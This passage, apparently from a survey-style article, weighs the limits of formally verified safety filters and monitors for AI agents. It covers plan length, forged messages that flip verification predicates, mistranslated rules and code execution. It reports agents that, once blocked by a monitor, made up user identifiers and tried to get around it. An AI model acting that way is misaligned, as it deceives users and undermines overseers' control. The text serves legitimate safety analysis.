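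According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task can take hundreds. They also found no adversarial test of a complete pipeline, even though attackers can target the verification components themselves. For an abstract model, these components include the code that decides which predicates are true. If a forged message can set "has confirmation" to true, the filter will permit calls it should block.

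Writing the predicates and rules still takes experts. Language models could draft them, but on one benchmark for translating task descriptions into a formal planning language, only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. A certificate for a mistranslated rule would still pass every check.

Blocking harmful calls may also keep agents from completing their tasks. In a study of customer-service tasks that the survey describes, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents made up user identifiers and tried to get around the monitor. With Baheri and Wei's filter, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models described above did better than those agents, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed none of its tasks, with or without the filter. All of these models had only six tools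 and could make at most ten calls.

Many agents also write and run their own programs, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider impossible to model in advance. If "run program" is treated as a single action, its possible outcomes must include every kind of harm the computer's permissions allow. A filter with a low limit would then have to forbid that action, which would rule out much of what people use these agents for.
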